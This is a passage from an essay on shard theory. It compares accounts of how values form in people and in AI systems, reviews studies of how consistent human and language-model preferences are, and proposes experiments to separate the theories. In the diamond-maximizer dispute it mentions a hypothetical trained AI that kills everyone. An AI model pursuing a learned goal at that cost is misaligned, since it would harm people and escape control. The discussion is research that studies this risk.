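The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a different route to consistency in *Value systematization* (2023). Systematization happens when someone comes to see her earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. Suppose a girl learns separately not to hit her brother, to share food with her friends and to feed the cat. Later she decides that all three are about preventing suffering. She might then start caring about fish and strangers abroad, although nobody rewarded her for it. This would help explain Filan's veganism, which Pope found unusual.

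Ngo compares systematization to science, where a new theory can explain an old one as a special case. Scientists can test a new theory against observations, but it is much less clear what would show that the girl had chosen the wrong principle. Her three habits also fit "look after those who depend on you", which would lead her to be devoted to her children but indifferent to fish. Systematization could therefore make each person more consistent without making different people agree.

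The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people's values already have more structure than a list of them suggests, because many derive from others. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never met the man, because a scorpion threatens his health. He expresses the idea with a formula in which r is how much someone values an outcome for itself:

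value of an outcome = r + the sum of its expected effects on other things she values

In his example, Miriam wants a flu vaccine only because she wants to avoid the flu. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having the flu is worth −100 to her, staying well is worth 0, and the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so the vaccine is worth 6 to her. If she learned that she was immune, the vaccine would be worth nothing to her.

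So her attitude to the vaccine changes with her circumstances while her basic values stay the same. This could also explain some of the inconsistency in the pond example. If the man doubts that the charity's money reaches anyone, he can care equally about both children and still throw the letter away.

De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex. His examples support the weaker claim that many values can be predicted from others. They do not show how many things a person values for their own sake, and his formula works equally well whether there is one such thing or a thousand. Something valued as a means can also become an end, as Mill observed about money, and the person then keeps valuing it after the original reason is gone.

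He also points out that a utility function hides this structure. It can show that Miriam ranks being vaccinated above not being vaccinated, but not that she does so because of the flu. Someone who knew only her ranking could not predict that she would lose interest in the vaccine if she learned she was immune.

### Shards that plan ahead

Some shard theorists expect that shards that can plan will gradually take control from those that can't. Chan gives the example of a "be healthy" shard that steers someone away from a sweet shop. The shard for sweets never becomes active, so reward never strengthens it, while the health shard keeps growing.

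Chan illustrates this with a model in which the chance that a person follows a shard depends on its strength relative to the others:

chance of following shard A = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are the strengths of two shards. If both start at 0, the person follows each one half the time. If the health shard grows to 3 while the other stays at 0, the person follows the health shard about 95 percent of the time.

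But the shard for sweets is as strong as ever. In the example of the thirsty girl, a reward changed only the weights of features that were present, so an unused tendency need not fade. People who gave up smoking years ago can still crave a cigarette in a bar where they used to smoke. Avoidance may let one shard control most of a person's behavior, but her preferences would still differ between situations. Chan suggests that in artificial networks, training methods that remove unused circuits might eliminate the inactive shards. He is unsure whether shards would compete for control in this way or merge.

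Thane Ruthenis, another AI alignment researcher, tries to reconcile situational values with a single deeper value. He was torn between the intuition that human values are a mess of contradictory habits and the intuition that everyone wants much the same thing at some very abstract level. He thinks the basic version of shard theory cannot explain how quickly people sometimes change. For example, someone who has given to local causes since childhood may stop after reading about utilitarianism, even though any utilitarian shard would be too new to outweigh the old habit. Similarly, a prisoner of a totalitarian state could work out which values the authorities want to see and display only those.

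Ruthenis therefore adds a planner, a part of the mind that searches for plans to satisfy all of a person's shards as well as possible. It could be separate from the shards or a coalition of the most advanced ones. On his account, the planner's goal is the deeper value that people share, and they keep it even when they find or lose a faith, since they are still looking for a life that satisfies them.

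A monk and a gangster could both hold this shared value, "satisfy your own shards", and still want different things. The planner also has to interpret each shard before satisfying it, and Ruthenis accepts that a shard often has more than one reasonable interpretation. A woman who is afraid of spiders might treat her fear as a nuisance and get rid of it, or conclude that she dislikes spiders and avoid them for life. A man brought up to follow strict moral rules might come to value the rules themselves, or decide that they were only a way of making people happy.

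### The diamond dispute

In 2022 Turner and Nate Soares of MIRI argued about what a mind with many shards would become if it could reflect on itself. Turner had imagined how someone might train an AI system to make large numbers of diamonds, a goal he chose to avoid the complexity of human values. The AI in his story kills everyone, so the story is not a plan for a safe system.

In the story, the system first learns about the world by prediction and by imitating people. Its trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects, so that it learns to respond specifically to diamonds. They set it harder and harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, with a diamond at the end of each. They also reward it for choosing a 50 percent chance of five diamonds over a guaranteed two, and penalise it for taking the two. The gamble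 is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so the system learns to value a higher expected number of diamonds.

Turner expects this to produce several shards, including ones for acquiring diamonds, seeing them, gaining power, winning games and pleasing people. At first the shards interfere with each other. For example, the system might stop to look at some nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to get 100 more. Collecting the 100 first and looking at the nearby ones afterwards would have satisfied both shards better. Once the system understands itself, its shards agree on improvements like this until it has one stable utility function. Because the shard for diamonds is strong, it rejects any agreement that would lead to fewer diamonds.

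Soares argued in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022) that tasks hard enough to make the system intelligent would also teach it to value things like understanding the world, and that it might come to care about glitter or about being near diamonds. His most important objection is that the outcome depends heavily on how a mind resolves conflicts between its values when it reflects on them. Most people could not bring themselves to kill 100,000 people one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant victims or less about those in front of him. A strong desire may also lose to a slight unease, as when a man who loves mocking his political opponents gives it up because it bothers him a little.

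Turner accepted that the system would have other shards and that some might not survive reflection. He thought a shard probably has to be active in many situations, including during reflection, to survive. It can fail to survive if it conflicts directly with other powerful shards. Shards for diamonds and staples compete only for materials, so the system could divide the materials between them, perhaps using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples. The man's enjoyment of mockery, however, conflicts directly with the purpose of his kindness.

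Two commenters raised the central question in the dispute, which is how much each shard influences the system when it reflects. One argued that the final preferences would come mainly from the shards most closely tied to reflection, such as curiosity or a desire for power, and that the system would treat its other shards as urges to plan around. He compared these to his own urge to eat ice cream whenever he sees it, which he doesn't regard as a moral value. The other treated reflection as one more context and asked to what extent training in mazes would make the system think of diamonds while reflecting.

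If the second commenter is right, a shard's strength in ordinary life is a poor guide to whether it will survive reflection. The man at the pond might reflect on his values in a philosophy seminar, where his concern for drowning children is weak and his liking for neat principles is strong. His values would become more consistent, but they would depend heavily on the setting in which he reflected.

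Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made the more basic objection that shard theory doesn't explain how simple rules such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" become shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with each other. Researchers already expected AI systems to start as a collection of crude rules and somehow become rational agents. In his view, shard theory moves this unexplained transition from the whole system to each shard.

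Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap. The story of the baby and the juice covers the first few steps, but it stops long before the baby can reach a compromise between valuing juice and valuing her father. Ngo similarly thinks that shard theorists are so keen to reject the picture of a perfectly rational agent that they neglect the most interesting question of how shards could develop into something like such an agent.

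### How consistent people's choices are

Economists can measure how close people come to having one utility function. Suppose apples cost £1 and oranges £2, and a shopper spends £10 on two apples and four oranges. Four apples and two oranges would have cost her only £8, so she seems to prefer what she bought. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends £10 on four apples and two oranges, although last week's basket would now have cost £8. No utility function that ranks more fruit above less is consistent with both choices.

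One measure of consistency is the fraction of each budget left after shrinking all budgets by the same proportion, just enough to remove such contradictions. The shopper scores 0.8 because £8 of her £10 budget would have been just enough to buy the basket she passed over. Someone with no contradictions scores 1.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi and colleagues gave this kind of test to more than 1,000 Dutch adults. Each person divided money between two accounts 25 times at different prices, knowing that a chance draw would decide which account paid out. The average consistency score was about 0.88, much higher than random choices would produce. People with more education and higher incomes tended to be more consistent. People who scored one standard deviation higher had, on average, 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, after the researchers controlled for other differences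 between people.

The link with education and wealth fits the idea that capable people are more consistent, though it does not show that inconsistency made anyone poorer. The test also covers only one kind of choice in one sitting. Someone who always put equal amounts in both accounts out of habit would score 1. The students who set higher prices on bets they had just rejected might also have scored well, because the test never measures the same preference in two ways.

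Reflection makes some choices more consistent. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which principles of rational choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When shown choices that broke a principle they had endorsed, many people changed those choices to fit it. This supports the fourth account, because these people treated inconsistency as a mistake.

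People also adjust their moral principles. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel studied people who strongly agreed that one should always save the most lives. The participants then considered a case in which most thought doing so would be wrong. Afterwards they agreed less with the principle, and the change lasted at least several hours.

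However, the principle people arrive at can depend on accidents. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders to philosophers and non-philosophers. One pair compared diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five with pushing someone in front of it to save the five. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects of order or wording.

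These results fit Soares's view of reflection better than the idea that everyone already has one settled ranking. People try to make their principles and judgments agree, but where they end up depends partly on where they start. However, the experiments allowed only a few minutes of reflection, and years of thought and argument might remove some of these effects.

### Whether language models have consistent preferences

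Researchers can ask a language model to make many thousands of choices, which no person would have the patience for. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving money or saving lives. They gave every outcome an average utility, μ, and a level of noise, σ, and looked for the numbers that best fitted the model's choices:

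chance of choosing A over B = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

The function Φ turns the result into a probability. If A has a utility of 1, B has a utility of 0 and both have noise of 0.5, the model should choose A about 92 percent of the time.

The choices of larger and more capable models fitted a single set of utilities more closely. The results also held when the researchers reworded the questions or translated them into other languages. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow, as the fourth account would predict. But their method treats the remaining contradictions as noise, so it can miss a pattern in them. They also never asked the models to choose while doing different kinds of work.

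In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), five models chose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Together with a second experiment on countries, the study collected over 1.2 million choices.

The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed. The average correlation between a model's rankings in two contexts was 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The exchange rates between outcomes changed much more. If a model gives saving a life a utility of 6 and receiving a sum of money a utility of 2, it values the life at three times the money. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest such ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. (This is the average of the five models' medians.)

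Some of the changes affected which outcome a model preferred. For six of seven world regions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

In the experiment on countries, the models answered questions such as which of two countries has better "vibes" or is more democratic. For Meta's Llama 70B, changing the task made a statistically significant difference in 37 percent of comparisons, compared with 10 percent for rewording the question and 5 percent for changing how randomly the model picks its words. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to context, and the smallest Llama model was the least sensitive. If situational values merged as capability increased,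 one would expect the opposite.

But a model with stable preferences might also answer this way. It may choose what it predicts a Reddit user would choose, as a novelist writes lines for a character she dislikes. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user wants.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. It used 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from worst to best. A ladder might run from a severe recession to a very mild one. Models chose between each version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one over the same alternative. If it picks the fourth version over some other outcome 50 percent of the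 time and the fifth only 48 percent, it fails for that ladder and outcome.

On average, the models passed in only 59.5 percent of cases. When they compared two versions directly, they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time, so they did not seem confused about which was better. The table shows how often six models passed with and without reasoning before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
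|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Consistency did not rise steadily with model size. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model was more consistent than the full one, both with and without reasoning. This is weak evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that consistency rises with size, because developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones, which might itself make a model more consistent.

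Reasoning helped five of the six models, especially the smallest, but GLM-4.5 got worse. This resembles what Nielsen and Rehbeck found in people. Reasoning helped much less on some subjects. With it, models passed 89 percent of the time on threats to life and species but only 39 percent on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people's writing about freedom contains more disagreement for models to learn from. However, they had only four ladders on threats to life and species and three on personal freedom.

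A single tiny dip counts as a failure on this test, but a model that gives the same answer for all seven versions passes. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table, but its choices changed very little from the worst versions to the best. It may have passed partly because the differences between versions rarely affected its choice.

### Context-dependence without reward

These studies show that language models' preferences depend on context more than Mazeika and colleagues suggested. Context dependence alone isn't enough to support shard theory, because shards also have to come from past reinforcement events, and none of the three studies traced a preference back to a reward.

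Language models' early training in predicting text could produce the same results by itself. People on Reddit express different opinions from journalists, so a model that has learned to predict both will favour different outcomes when it writes in each style. This explanation is much closer to Leibo and colleagues' theory of appropriateness than to shard theory's example of the baby and her juice. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that the effects of context come from this early training, because they found them in models of different designs from three countries. They did not test this by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning.

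Ajayi and colleagues did include one model, GLM-4.5 Base, that had only learned to predict text. It passed their test 10.1 percent of the time, but its choices still tended to favour the better versions on a ladder. A model can therefore acquire something like preferences, though very inconsistent ones, before it receives any reward. The fully trained version passed 79.5 percent of the time without reasoning. The researchers had to measure the two versions differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that later training made the model's preferences more consistent.

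Only reward could have taught the mouse in the maze study to seek both the cheese and the corner, so the study is much better evidence for shards. Shard theorists could count every correction of a wrong prediction as a kind of reinforcement, and the language models' habits would then count as shards too. But the theory would no longer differ from the view that people learn their values by predicting what others say and do.

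## Tests that would separate shard theory from its rivals

Some critics think shard theory would fit almost any result, even if "reinforcement" does not include every corrected prediction. Ngo has complained that it is neither a theory nor a hypothesis. He thinks it mostly restates what many machine learning researchers already assume, that a neural network is a collection of rules of thumb.

Turner replies that this assumption usually makes people think of many shallow statistical shortcuts working side by side. Shard theory holds that simple tendencies link together and intelligence gradually develops out of them. This claim is more specific, though most of the steps are still missing.

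### Whether shard theory forbids anything

Chan points out that shard theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding shards, even with a complete description of the system. He adds that one can divide almost any agent's behaviour into fragments. A chess program that always plays the move most likely to win will usually save a threatened queen and attack an exposed king. An observer could call these tendencies a "queen shard" and a "king shard", although the program has only one goal.

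Under shard theory, the fragments also have different goals, such as getting juice or sweets, which is not true of the chess program. Chan writes that the idea of fragments with different goals does not match his inner experience, but others find that it matches theirs, and introspection is a poor guide to how a brain works.

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* treats the word "shard" as a definition more than a prediction. Suppose a robot spins around, then picks up a can and gets a reward, and crude credit assignment strengthens both actions. The essay defines shards as computations that were useful for getting reward, so the spinning is not part of one. A network could therefore be full of useless habits without contradicting the definition. A looser definition that covers every influence reward leaves behind would include the spinning, but it would rule out even fewer possible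 results.

According to the same essay, the theory is easier to falsify for people than for networks trained by standard reinforcement learning. Programmers choose an algorithm that strengthens whatever came before a reward, so we would expect a network's habits to reflect past rewards. Nobody knows for certain that human brains learn this way, so the claim about people is more informative, though people are also much harder to experiment on.

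Turner has conceded that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake, because it does not yet make precise predictions. But he thinks evidence against its assumptions could refute it. It would fail if the brain did not learn by reinforcement, and it would explain little if evolution had built most of the mind from specialised modules. Such evidence would not separate shard theory from Byrnes's account, however, because Byrnes also thinks the cortex learns from scratch and reward trains it. The heritability of values cannot separate them either, because both accounts allow inherited differences in reward.

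Turner also argues that a prediction can be clear enough to check even if the reasoning behind it is informal. He predicted that the network in the maze study would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes go to the top-right corner, and it did. This supports the theory only modestly, because researchers already knew that networks trained this way could pursue the wrong goal.

David Udell, a supporter of shard theory, acknowledges in the overview to the series by Pope and colleagues that the theory fails to explain some facts about people, and that these failures might falsify it.

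Pope and Turner say shard theory rules out people becoming timid around tall sunflowers, but this example works only if few people have had bad experiences among sunflowers. If children in some region often met wild boar in the sunflower fields, the theory would predict that they grow up timid there. The theory rules out an influence on behavior only if nothing in the person's history of reward could have produced it.

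Rival accounts rule out different observations. Byrnes could explain timidity around sunflowers if tall shapes that block the view set off an inborn reaction, while Millidge could explain it if people tell frightening stories about sunflowers. To decide between them, a researcher would have to find timid people and learn what had happened to them, what they had heard about sunflowers, and how they reacted to such shapes as babies.

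It is also unclear how long shard theory is supposed to apply. In the online discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* (2026), one participant argues that it describes current language models fairly well but does not rule out that smarter ones will pursue either a single goal or reward. Another asks whether it describes only an intermediate stage, since some of its supporters expect shards that plan ahead to take control. If it does, supporters need to say roughly when that stage ends. Otherwise they could explain an inconsistent adult by saying that her shards are still competing, and a consistent one by saying that the competition is over.

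### Why choices alone often cannot decide

Suppose a woman would take $500 today over $505 tomorrow, but would rather have $505 in 366 days than $500 in 365. In both cases she can earn $5 by waiting one more day. If each day of delay reduced the value of money by the same proportion, she could not make both choices, because the first implies that a day's delay reduces the value by more than about 1 percent and the second implies that it reduces it by less.

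She might seem to have two competing influences, one that wants cash now and another that wants the larger sum. But a single rule, known as hyperbolic discounting, also fits:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is the present value of the money to her, A is the amount, D is the delay in days, and k measures her impatience. With k at 0.02 per day, the values are as follows.

| Option | Value to her now |
|---|---|
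| $500 today | 500 |
| $505 tomorrow | 495.1 |
| $500 in 365 days | 60.2 |
| $505 in 366 days | 60.7 |

An explanation based on shards works equally well. Suppose one shard counts every dollar as 1, and another adds 10 to any sum she can spend today. Then $500 today is worth 510 to her, so she prefers it to $505 tomorrow. When both payments are a year away, the second shard is inactive and she prefers the $505.

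Further choices could separate these two explanations. If the experimenter gradually moves both payments into the future, the hyperbolic rule predicts that she will switch to the larger sum once the smaller one is more than 50 days away. The shard story predicts that she will switch as soon as neither payment is available today.

But both explanations are easy to adjust if their predictions fail. If she switches at 50 days, a shard theorist can say that the urge to spend fades gradually as the payment gets further away. If she becomes more impatient when she sees the cash on a table, someone who prefers the hyperbolic rule can say that the sight of cash raises k.

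Repairs like these are always possible if context can affect utility without limit. Let π(a|c) be the probability that someone takes action a in context c, and suppose it is never exactly zero. Give each action this utility:

U(a, c) = log π(a|c)

An agent that picks each action with probability proportional to e^U behaves exactly like the person in every context, because U = log π and so e^U = π.

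Suppose the man at the pond has a 95 percent chance of saving the drowning child and a 2 percent chance of giving money when he reads the charity's letter. If the utility of helping is the log of each probability, it is about −0.05 at the pond and −3.9 for the letter. These utilities reproduce his behaviour perfectly but don't explain it, because they are only his probabilities in another form.

Anyone can describe the same probabilities as shards by inventing one shard for each context. Some version of shard theory will fit any record of what a person did, as will some version of Leibo and colleagues' theory in its most general form. The theories can be tested against each other only if each limits what can change a person's choices.

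### What each account must rule out

To be testable, shard theory needs a limit on how influences change. A suitable limit is that a reward or penalty alters only the thoughts and tendencies active around that time, and that these affect a later situation more the more it resembles the original one. Supporters also have to say in advance what counts as a reward, because the limit rules nothing out if they can add internal rewards after seeing the results.

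Byrnes's account requires a short, fixed list of inborn signals. If the account is right, a person can come to want only things she has learned to associate with one of those signals, and her desire must change when the inborn circuit's response changes.

Accounts based on culture and prediction require motivation to depend on what people have seen and heard, whether or not any of it brought them a reward. Otherwise, these accounts could explain every effect of reward as the result of people learning to expect it.

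A single set of preferences can depend on many things, including hunger and the time of day, but researchers must list them before the test. A person's choices may then change only with the things listed or with new information about the outcomes, not with the wording of a question.

These limits are stricter than any that supporters of the four accounts have committed to. The table shows what each account predicts under them. An asterisk marks a prediction that is inferred from the limits and that the account's supporters do not appear to have made.

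| Experiment | Shard theory | Innate drives | Culture and prediction | Single set of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups know the same facts but get rewards for different things | They want different things, even after the rewards stop | The difference fades after the rewards stop | Little difference* | No difference* |
| A bodily need changes without any new experience | No new desire until there are new rewards* | Desire changes immediately | Desire changes only if people know how someone with that need behaves* | Desire changes if people know what would meet the need* |
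| People see others follow a norm but get no reward | They learn the norm without caring about it* | They care only if imagining approval is rewarding* | They come to care about it | They care only if it tells them something about outcomes* |
| Situations become less and less like the original one | The influence weakens gradually | The influence lasts while the same concept comes to mind* | Behaviour changes suddenly when people see a different kind of situation* | No change if the outcomes are the same* |
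| Researchers disable one circuit | One value weakens and the others remain | Every value that depends on that inborn drive weakens* | Judgments about what is appropriate get worse in general* | Choices of all kinds become less consistent* |
| People reflect for months | They become more consistent, but where they end up depends on where they started | Conflicts between drives continue* | Their views move towards those of people around them* | They reach the same ranking whatever order they consider things in* |

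### Changing rewards but not knowledge

An experimenter could teach pairs of children two new games. In each pair, one child wins sweets only at the first game, and the other wins them only at the second. Each child watches all of the other's turns, so both know that the games offer equal rewards. Weeks later, each child can play either game alone for no reward.

If the children preferred the games at which they won, this would count against the idea of a single set of preferences and the view that observation matters more than reward. If the preference also survived many turns without sweets, it would count against Byrnes's account. If the children showed no preference at all, that would be a serious problem for shard theory.

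No published experiment seems to do exactly this. The USC Dornsife study of how rewards affect concern for another person comes fairly close, but an inborn social drive could also explain its result.

It is hard to give two people the same knowledge. A child who wins a sweet learns what winning that game feels like, but a child watching her does not. Another difficulty, which Turner raises, is that the effect of a reward depends on why the person thinks it came. If a boy gets a banana after sharing a toy, he may think it is for sharing, for being quiet or for nothing in particular. Researchers would have to ask him what he thinks it was for before the final test. Otherwise a shard theorist could explain any result by deciding afterwards what the boy had been thinking.

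Artificial networks avoid many of these problems, because researchers can give two copies the same experiences in a different order. Chan describes an extreme case in which order matters. A learner that expects no reward from untried options and always picks the best option it knows will forever repeat the first route that brings a reward. A learner that explores more could find a better one.

But networks can also differ by chance. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of a language model on the same examples, varying only the order of the examples and a few random starting values. The copies scored about equally well on ordinary test questions, but their scores varied widely on some unusual ones. Researchers would therefore need many copies in each group before attributing a difference to reward.

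### Changing needs and showing people norms

The salt experiment tested a change in need, and its result counts against the strict version of shard theory. The test is harder in people because adults have felt nearly every bodily need. If a drug makes a man hungry and he wants bread, an inborn circuit may be responding to his hunger. But he has also eaten bread when hungry thousands of times, so past rewards could have built a shard that hunger activates. A single set of preferences would also explain why he wants bread, since he knows it is filling.

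A human test that matched the salt experiment would need a drive the participants had never felt. Puberty brings one, but it takes years, and children usually hear a lot about sex before they feel any desire for it.

House and colleagues did not test whether their videos about norms had a lasting effect. An experiment could test whether lasting change requires reward by giving people a drug that weakens their response to social approval. If they came to care about a new norm as much as people who hadn't taken the drug, shard theory and Byrnes's account would both lose support. If they came to care less, the view that prediction alone creates motivation would lose support.

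Such a drug might also make people less attentive or less interested in anything, so researchers would have to check that it weakened the pleasure of imagining approval but left memory and the enjoyment of other things intact. Even then, a shard theorist could suggest that people had privately rewarded themselves for following the norm.

### Situations that gradually become less similar

Shard theory predicts that a learned influence on behaviour will weaken as the situation becomes less like the one in which reward built it. Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish found this pattern in *Discriminability and Stimulus Generalization* (1956). They rewarded pigeons for pecking a key lit with one colour, then stopped the rewards and varied the colour. The pigeons pecked less the further the colour was from the original.

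An experiment on a moral value might start with people who were often praised as children for comforting someone in tears. It could vary the sufferer's age, distance and visible distress, while telling participants that their help is certain to work, so that doubts about effectiveness do not affect the result. If participants were less willing to help as the case became less familiar, this would count against the view that they act on a single set of preferences in which these differences don't matter.

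One problem is deciding which situations are similar. A drowning child and a hungry child abroad look very different, but a moral philosopher may consider them nearly identical. If researchers judge similarity by how people behave, the prediction cannot fail. A better method would be to have one group rate how similar the situations are and then test a different group.

Abstract ideas could also extend a value to situations that look nothing like the one in which it was learned. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024) argues that shard theory resembles conditioning but does not address such top-down influences. Suppose a woman reads Singer's argument and starts giving to charities abroad as readily as she would help a child in front of her. If people often changed in this way without any new rewards, it would count against the strict version of shard theory and fit Ngo's value systematization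 better.

### Looking for separate circuits

In a stronger test than the maze study, researchers would define in advance what counts as a shard. For example, a circuit might count as a juice shard if disabling it greatly reduced juice-seeking but left toy-seeking almost unchanged. If researchers repeatedly failed to find such circuits in networks that clearly pursued several goals, the claim that reward builds separate parts would be in doubt.

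Some research on human brains favours a shared system. In *The Root of All Value* (2012), Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed brain-scanning studies and concluded that activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracks how much people value different things, such as food and money. In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (2011), Nathalie Camille and colleagues found that people with damage to this region contradicted their own earlier choices more often than healthy people did, as we would expect if choices relied on a shared system there.

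This does not rule out shards, because competing influences might also have to meet before a person can settle on one plan. It would be better evidence against shards if brain damage never removed one learned concern and spared the rest. But a stroke or an injury usually destroys many circuits at once, and ordinary brain scans combine the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point, so a shard made of scattered neurons could easily go undetected.

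### Giving people time to reflect

If people became more consistent after long reflection, this alone would not count against shard theory, since Turner also expects conflicts between shards to be resolved.

A better test would randomly assign people to consider the same moral arguments in different orders over several months, some in quiet surroundings and others while volunteering at a hospital. If the groups ended up with the same views on average, this would support the idea that each person had a settled ranking to discover. If their views differed depending on the order or surroundings, this would support shard theory, though the hospital volunteers might also learn new facts or adopt the views of the staff.

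Unlike the brief experiments with philosophers, such a study would be expensive, and participants would talk to friends and read the news during it. It would also have no obvious stopping point. If the differences remained after six months, someone who believed in a settled ranking could always ask for another six, so both sides would need to agree beforehand on how quickly the differences should shrink.

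Researchers can make copies of a language model reflect from the same starting point, which they can't do with a person. They could show each copy the arguments in a different order and then compare the copies' choices on new cases. But a model might agree with whatever it read last because it predicts that the user wants this, and its answers would then show little about how reflection changes what a person cares about.
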